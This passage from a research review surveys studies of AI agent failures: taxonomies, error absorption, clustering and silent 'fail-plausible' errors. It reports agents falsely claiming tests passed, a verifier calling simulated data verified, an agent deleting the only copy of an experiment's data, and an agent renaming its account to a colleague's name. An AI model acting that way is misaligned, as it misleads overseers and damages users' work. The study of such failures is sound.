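Only the shop figures can also be given as a share of all runs. Barke and colleagues ran each of 115 shop tasks once, and 39 runs failed. Misread output was the deciding cause of failure in 8 of the 115 runs (7%), and underspecified requests were in 13 (11%). In the other settings, they started from runs that already contained failures, so the overall failure rate is unknown.

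The shop agent ran on GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, and the web, file and mixed runs come from datasets that first appeared in 2025. The ranking may differ for current models.

### Every failure label in a trace

Cemri and colleagues count differently. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes, and a trace receives a label for every mode it contains, whether or not that mode decided the outcome. The collection includes successful runs as well as failed ones. These are the shares in the third version of the paper:

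| Failure mode | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Repeats a completed step | 15.7% |
| Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% |
| Verifies incorrectly | 9.1% |
| Verifies incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| Drifts from the task | 7.4% |
| Doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| Stops too early | 6.2% |
| Loses conversation history | 2.8% |
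| Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Disobeys its role | 1.5% |
| Withholds information | 0.85% |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they are shares of labels. Each mode counts at most once per trace, which means that

share of runs with a mode = share of labels × average number of labels per run.

Repeated steps occur in 31% of runs if traces average two labels each, and in 63% if they average four. A trace with ten labels also counts ten times as much as a trace with one.

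Six experts read 150 traces to develop the modes. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces over several rounds, revising the definitions until their kappa reached 0.88. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full set of 1,642 traces. On traces that experts had also labelled, o1 agreed with 94% of their decisions, but its kappa was only 0.77 because most modes are absent from most traces, and two labellers would agree about 74% of the time by chance. The model missed 23% of the modes that the experts had marked, and about one in six of the modes it marked was wrong by their standard. Cemri and colleagues warn that it may confuse modes with similar symptoms.

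Repeated steps and failures to stop make up 28% of MAST's labels, and both can waste time without changing the answer. MAST has no labels for invalid calls, blocked access or system faults, so it can't be used to calculate a share of announced failures to compare with the 11%.

The mix of systems affects these figures too. Half the traces come from coding tasks. GPT-4o produced 721 of the 1,642 traces, and a 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama, a small model from 2023, produced 200. The newest model in the set is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. The design of the system also matters. With the same model and tasks, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures of system design and coordination than ChatDev, another multi-agent coding system, but 1.56 times as many verification failures.

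### Breakdowns from newer benchmarks

Several 2026 studies include newer models, though none repeats either of these counts. In *WORLDBENCH*, Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,600 office tasks in seven languages. Each task came with up to 20 distracting files, such as old versions of the right document. They read 400 failed runs and sorted them into six patterns.

| Pattern | All failed runs | English | Other languages |
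|---|---|---|---|
| Edited a file that resembled the right one | 24.6% | 27.1% | 22.8% |
| Reread files without acting | 19.1% | 21.4% | 17.5% |
| Used a shell command where a safer tool existed | 17.8% | 19.6% | 16.5% |
| Wrote values in the wrong local format | 15.2% | 6.8% | 21.4% |
| Stopped early | 13.7% | 14.9% | 12.7% |
| Wrote a malformed action | 9.6% | 10.2% | 9.1% |

In one Italian task, an office manager in Bologna wanted to mark a building case as expired in the current year's register. The agent marked it in last year's register, then found the right file and marked it there too. A check of the target file passed, but last year's register still contained the unrequested change.

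Studies that collect only failed runs would miss changes to the wrong file if the benchmark checked only the target file. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the task checks in 59.3% of runs, but it passed and left every other file unchanged in only 49.2%. About one in six passing runs therefore included an unwanted change. These changes include files altered by careless shell commands as well as files the agent mistook for the right one.

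Malformed actions were much more common in the same study than in Barke and colleagues' data, which included only one invalid call. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, averaged 0.40 malformed actions per task, and the weakest model averaged 5.10. The software left the files unchanged after a malformed action, so the agent could try again.

These shares come from both strong and very weak models, working among files chosen to mislead them. Most of the overall shares don't correspond to a whole number of runs out of 400, so they may be weighted averages. The shares show that agents edit look-alike files fairly often when such files are present, but ordinary folders may contain fewer of them.

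Agents' Last Exam, the benchmark of professional tasks by Sun and colleagues, gives a breakdown for Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model that newer ones have since overtaken. Leaving out timeouts, the failures divide as follows:

| Group | Cause | Share of classified failures |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Wrong strategy | 30% |
| Approach | Incomplete or abandoned work | 17% |
| Understanding | Missing professional knowledge | 25% |
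| Understanding | Made-up data or results | 6% |
| Execution | Output in the wrong format, place or structure | 10% |
| Execution | Bug in the agent's own code | 8% |
| Execution | Trouble operating a graphical program | 4% |

Missing knowledge is a large category here partly because the tasks come from specialists in 55 fields. An agent that reschedules meetings needs little specialist knowledge.

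Language models produced these labels. One wrote an analysis of each failed run, and GPT-4o assigned the category. Models are not very good at this. Even with the extra evidence AgentRx supplies, GPT-5 chose the same category as the human annotators in only 46% to 66% of runs, depending on the setting. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, GPT-5.1 was the most accurate model without such help, at 18.15%. A difference of a few points between two automatically labelled categories is therefore weak evidence that one is more common than the other.

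Newer models may misread results less often. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated cloud incidents, using models including Gemini 3 Flash. When an agent missed the cause, it had usually never fetched the relevant evidence. Agents rarely had the evidence and ignored it. In the older cloud runs that Barke and colleagues labelled, misread output was the largest category. The two studies use different tasks and definitions, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

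Jha and colleagues also ran each scenario several times. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent reached the right diagnosis at least once in 89% of scenarios but did so every time in only 51%. A dataset with one run per task, such as the shop runs, would contain a somewhat different set of failures if it were collected again.

### Failures that developers report

Benchmarks may also differ from real use. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) covers 1,196 failures from problem reports and proposed code changes in 229 GitHub projects. It attributes 51.7% of them to the agent, 47.5% to something outside the agent, and 0.8% to a mix of the two.

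The most common type was a failure of an external tool or service, at 26.3%, followed by the agent's misuse of a tool, at 14.9%. Planning failures made up 0.7% and misinterpreted input 1.0%. On a sample of 150 failures, a second annotator agreed with the original labels at a kappa of 0.71 for who was at fault and 0.65 for the specific type.

External failures are much more prominent on GitHub than in the runs that Barke and colleagues labelled, where blocked access and system faults were together the deciding failure in 11%. The way each team found its failures probably explains much of the gap. A benchmark compares the outcome with a correct one, so it can expose a failure that produced no error message. A developer has to notice a problem before reporting it, and an outage is easier to notice than a plausible wrong number. Li and colleagues also searched for words such as "error", "timeout"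 and "crash", which further favours failures that produce a visible error. They say their shares do not estimate how common failures are in practice.

Their data end in mid-2025, so they don't describe current models either, but they do show how much a taxonomy can leave out. By the researchers' mapping, 63% of the GitHub failures belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. When the researchers examined 50 failures individually, they judged that MAST could not express 39.

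### The nearest estimate for each class

No study counts errors by the information a check would need to catch them, so the table below pairs each class with the closest published labels. The confidence column rates how well each figure estimates the frequency of its class, not the quality of the study.

| Class | Nearest published label | Range found | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong referent | Ranaldi and colleagues: edited a look-alike file | 24.6% of failed runs | Low: the researchers planted the look-alikes |
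| Value understood differently | Ranaldi and colleagues: wrong local format | 6.8% of failed runs in English, 21.4% in other languages | Low: covers only one source of mismatch |
| Wrong or misread result | Barke and colleagues: misread tool output | 20.5–34.1% of failed runs | Moderate for misreading by older models; none for false data |
| Stale observation | None | No estimate | None |
| Omitted step | Barke and colleagues: departure from instructions or plan | 18.2–33.3% of failed runs | Low: includes unplanned extra actions |
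| Omitted step | Ranaldi and colleagues: stopped early; Sun and colleagues: incomplete or abandoned work | 13.7% of failed runs; 17% of classified failures | Moderate that omissions are common; low for the exact share |
| Misread goal | Barke and colleagues: misread intent | 0–15.4% of failed runs | Low: excludes underspecified requests |
| Handoff loss | Cemri and colleagues: withheld information | 0.85% of labels | Low: probably an undercount |
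| Altered instruction or claim | Barke and colleagues: invented or omitted information | 2.6–17.8% of failed runs | Low: covers far more than messages between agents |

The wrong-format figure is an example of a loose match. Ranaldi and colleagues' checks fail American date order in an Italian document, which can mislead a reader because 04/03 could mean 4 March or 3 April. They also fail an amount written with a decimal point where Italian uses a comma, though many readers would still understand it.

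Neither of the large taxonomies has a separate label for wrong referents. If an agent moves the review with the wrong Alex, an annotator using Barke and colleagues' labels might choose misread output, because the search had returned both meetings. An annotator using MAST might choose failure to ask for clarification. In either case, a later reader could not pick out the wrong-person errors from the total.

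Stale observations are even harder to count. If a colleague books Thursday at three after the agent has checked the calendar, the trace shows only a free slot followed by a sensible action, because the agent never saw the booking. An annotator may find no error, or may record a missing verification. The error can hardly arise in WORLDBENCH, since each run starts with a fresh copy of the files and only the agent changes them.

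The table's figures can't be added to get a total for all locally well-formed errors, because the studies cover different tasks and models and their labels overlap. The highest shares of failed runs for each class already add up to 147%. For example, an agent that writes to five of eight attendees and then finishes has departed from its plan in one scheme, stopped early in another and left incomplete work in a third, so adding those shares would count the same type of error three times. The 0.85% for withheld information also can't be added to the others because it is a share of labels, not of failed runs.

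A developer could get better rates for a particular agent by sampling its ordinary runs, including those that appeared to succeed. For a calendar agent, counting wrong referents would require a record of which meeting the user meant, and counting stale observations would require a record of the calendar both when the agent read it and when it made the change.

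## Whether errors are absorbed, spread or discovered

Suppose an agent is asked to move a launch review with one Alex but moves the review with a different Alex. It may notice at once and move the review back before anyone is affected, in which case counts of failed runs leave out the error. It may instead tell eight attendees the wrong date. Or the mistake may stay on the calendar until someone arrives for the meeting on Thursday and finds nobody else there.

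### Errors in successful runs

*MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) searched both successful and failed runs for implicit failures, which it defines as local errors that don't decide the outcome by themselves. The study used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge 1,828 traces from nine pairings of a multi-agent system with a benchmark. The model flagged at least one implicit failure in 140 of 258 successful runs (54.3%) and 1,181 of 1,570 failed runs (75.2%).

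Malformed output made up 0.2% of the errors. Failed tool calls, which usually produce an error message, made up 24.5%. Most of the rest were wrong actions (23.0%), unnecessary actions (16.4%), hallucinations (15.3%), incomplete actions (9.1%) and reasoning errors (8.6%). Not all of these are locally well-formed errors, since an unnecessary action may only waste time.

The researchers then classified what happened after each of the 3,044 errors.

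| What happened next | Example | In successful runs | In failed runs | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | The agent repeated the call, or ignored the result | 77 | 1,037 | 36.6% |
| The agent corrected itself | It opened the wrong web page, then the right one | 34 | 585 | 20.3% |
| The error spread | An agent accepted another's inconsistent claims and reasoned from them | 51 | 485 | 17.6% |
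| The agent found another route | Its algebra failed, so it wrote a program | 23 | 412 | 14.3% |
| A managing agent stepped in | It replaced a failed video download with a web search | 36 | 262 | 9.8% |
| Another agent repaired it | A reviewer fixed a tester's faulty code | 4 | 38 | 1.4% |

With trivial cases excluded, agents absorbed 72.2% of the errors and the other 27.8% spread. The count also excluded errors that decided the outcome by themselves, so the 72.2% may not hold for errors in general. Agents absorbed errors about as often in failed runs (73%, calculated from the table) as in successful ones (66%), so a high absorption rate doesn't mean a system succeeds more often. Most of the traces come from GPT-4o and other old models.

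The judge model was fairly precise. Two people reviewed 73 of its findings, and both accepted 64 of them. But they found 21 errors that it had missed in the same 45 traces. Many of these were in long coding runs, where an agent reported that tests had passed when it had never run them, or continued as if it had changed code that it hadn't. The judge may undercount the errors that are hardest to see.

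### Repairing one error and running again

To test whether these errors matter, Huang and colleagues restored a run to the point of an error, corrected the faulty step and let the agents continue. Agents don't behave identically each time, so the researchers also restarted runs from the same point without changing anything. They used 50 failed runs from each of seven combinations.

| System and benchmark | Failed runs that succeed when restarted unchanged | Failed runs that succeed after the repair | Difference in points |
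|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, general knowledge | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 |
| MathChat, general knowledge | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 |
| ChatDev, general knowledge | 8.0% | 35.8% | +27.8 |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 |
| MathChat, school maths | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 |
| Magentic-One, assistant tasks | 2.7% | 7.6% | +4.9 |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 |

The last three differences are small enough to be due to chance. Without the unchanged restarts as a comparison, the school maths result would have looked like a 49.4% rescue rate, even though most of those runs would probably have recovered anyway.

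The large gains suggest that some errors labelled as not decisive did contribute to the failure. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, and it is probably stronger than the models that ran the agents. It was told to fix only the identified error, but a better-written step may also have helped with the rest of the problem. Only one error was repaired at a time, so the test provides little evidence about runs with several errors.

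### Debates that recover and debates that don't

Successful debates between agents also differed from failed ones in whether the agents recovered from errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 failed debates on subjects such as medicine, finance and coding. In most, each agent answered alone, then read the others' answers and could revise its own over up to five rounds.

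For comparison, a model searched 500 successful debates for errors without being told the outcomes, and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. These debates come from the same six datasets as the failed debates in this table.

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reaching consensus | 51% | 93% |
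| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Recovery: keeping a wrong framing after a correction | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in debates that ended on right and wrong answers. The large differences appeared later, when agents had to respond to disagreement. Part of the gap in recovery follows from the definition, since a debate that ends on a wrong answer has almost always failed to recover from some error. The model that labelled the failed debates also had access to their outcome, so Pitre and colleagues interpret only the large gaps.

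Agents often followed the majority whether or not it was right. Based on the published shares, groups whose majority started out wrong reached the right answer about 34% of the time, while groups whose majority started out right ended up wrong about 9% of the time. Giving agents access to evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two of the datasets. Raising the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference.

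An agent in a debate can withdraw a wrong answer without consequences, unlike an agent that has already emailed eight attendees. The study also used mostly small open models and provides little evidence about long tasks where agents work through files and tools.

### How errors add up over a long run

A simple calculation shows why absorption matters. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of containing an error and a run takes 50 steps. The chance that the run contains at least one error is

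1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%.

If agents absorb 72% of errors, the chance of a surviving error at each step falls to 0.02 × 0.28 = 0.0056, and the chance that the run contains at least one is

1 − 0.9944⁵⁰ = 24%.

The 2% is invented, and the 72% comes from Huang and colleagues. If agents absorbed only 30% of errors, 51% of runs would contain a surviving one.

Both formulas assume independence, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance that an error occurs or is absorbed at any other step. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats this as a useful starting model that hasn't been confirmed as a law. It suggests that runs tend to go either well or badly off course.

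Data on individual steps support that view. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs on coding, command-line and scientific tasks. They counted a step as wrong if the agent should have known better at the time and the step led away from a solution.

| Type of task | Next step is wrong after a correct step | Next step is wrong after a wrong step |
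|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Command line | 5.3% | 58.1% |

Errors therefore come in clusters. If 2% of steps are wrong on average and errors are independent, about 64% of 50-step runs contain an error. If the average stays at 2% but each wrong step is followed by another 40.4% of the time, about 46% do. Runs still average one error each, so the affected runs contain more errors (2.2 on average, up from 1.6). Some of the clustering may come from difficult tasks, where every step is more likely to go wrong, rather than from one error causing the next.

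### Why silent errors may survive more often

The 72% figure probably overstates how often silent errors are absorbed, because it includes failed tool calls, and Kraishan found that agents notice explicit errors far more often than plausible wrong values. *MASIF* doesn't break absorption down by type of error, so nobody can calculate a separate rate for silent errors from its published figures.

Rahman and colleagues found much less recovery. After the first mistake, 30.5% of runs still solved the task, and in 38.5% the agent never acknowledged the mistake. When no error message appeared, agents noticed the mistake in only about one run in seven. These figures leave out the minor slips that *MASIF* includes and measure recovery by run instead of by error, so they aren't directly comparable with those in *MASIF*.

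Feedback from the task greatly affected how often agents succeeded. Coding agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages revealed problems they had missed. Command-line agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. A calendar gives an agent little such feedback, since it returns no error when the agent books a meeting with the wrong Alex.

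Agents seldom recheck a result that seems valid, which Kaynar and colleagues call silent ingestion. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. Explicit errors aren't always easier to fix, however. Agents denied permission to read a file reached the right answer in only 6.6% of runs, compared with 39.5% for partial data, but they admitted failure more often, in 78.1% of runs compared with 22.2%.

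An error can also appear absorbed when it isn't. Kraishan compared the final state of the simulated systems in runs with and without faults. The states matched in 60.4% of runs with a plausible wrong value and 59.6% of runs with a timeout, close to the 63.3% for two runs without faults. But a wrong value that the agent only reads may change its report to the user without changing the system's state. If a user asks how many people have accepted an invitation, the agent may give the wrong number even though the calendar is correct.

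An agent can solve its task while causing permanent damage that the benchmark misses. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The agent then finished the project, and the benchmark recorded a success.

### Evidence that nobody uses

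The information needed to catch an error is often in the trace. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a model annotated 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them (72%), the trace contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but no agent acted on it in 60 of those 68. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

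In runs where the researchers could measure its position, the error typically entered 18% of the way through and became visible much later. Agents retried or changed their plan in 34 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief. The study covers only failed runs, so it leaves out cases where a response worked. It also doesn't report how well the model's annotations agree with human ones.

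The paper's main example shows how an error can spread outside the agent's own context. An agent in a simulated company needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" instead of finding Turner, sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restarting the agent from an earlier point would clear its false belief, but the account would keep its new name.

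### How long errors stay hidden

Benchmark runs end within minutes or hours, so they can't measure how long an error lasts in ordinary use. The personal-assistant system that Wu studied ran continuously, with about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks. Its 22 documented incidents went undetected for 13 hours to 60 days. Some were ordinary software faults, not agent errors, but in every incident the automated indicators showed nothing wrong for a time.

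In the 13-hour incident, an agent saved notes in `HEARTBEAT.md`. The name was available and the write succeeded, but the surrounding software reserved that file for a control signal. Once the file contained text, the model answered every message with a short code meaning that nothing needed attention. Another program removed the code before delivery, so the user received nothing.

In the 60-day incident, a backup job was failing because the operating system had denied it access to an external drive. The operating system also blocked the tools meant to diagnose the problem, so they returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal.

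A person reading the assistant's output noticed about 70% of the failures, with complaints such as "this digest looks shallow". Unit tests found almost none, partly because faults that tests caught early never became incidents and so were not in Wu's sample. Wu also warns that the operator may have been unusually attentive, and a busier user could have taken longer to notice the same failures.

### How an error page became a platform crisis

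Wu uses the term "fail-plausible" for a system that turns an internal error into coherent but false output. In one incident, a nightly job was supposed to find common themes in about 290 notes:

1. A malformed character in a note cut short a request to a language model.
2. The service returned an error, "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. A logging function wrote the error to the channel that carried the job's results, so the system stored the error text as if it were a finding from the notes.
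4. A second model, looking for themes in these findings, wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and there was no such crisis.
5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

At step two the failure was explicit, and software could have detected it from the status code. By step four it had become fluent text, which would have passed a check that the digest was a string of reasonable length. The most important repair was to send diagnostic messages to a separate channel so that they could no longer enter the results. Fixing only the malformed character would have allowed the next error message to enter the results in the same way.

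Wu documents four fail-plausible incidents. In one, the model call for a weekly review failed. Ordinary code filled the review with leftover headings, then recorded that the model had written it.

### Checks that stop repeats

Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the automated checks in place at the time could have caught them. Those checks would not have fully prevented any of the incidents, though they might have given a partial warning of two (13%). Twelve of the 15 were kinds of failure that no check had ever covered. By Wu's own assessment, the checks added afterwards would block 13 of the 15 (87%) from recurring, counting some partial protection. This figure is not a count of repeat failures that the checks had stopped.

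A new check can also fail silently. Wu's team tests each one by deliberately causing the fault it should catch. When one of these tests produced no alarm, the team discovered that 67 checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time.

Wu's study covers a single system and had no independent coders. It also includes only failures that someone eventually discovered. *FailureAtlas* describes the same gap in issue trackers and incident reports, where silent failures are under-represented because nothing flags them. The longest silent failure Wu recorded went undiscovered for sixty days, but a fault still hidden when the study closed could already have lasted longer.
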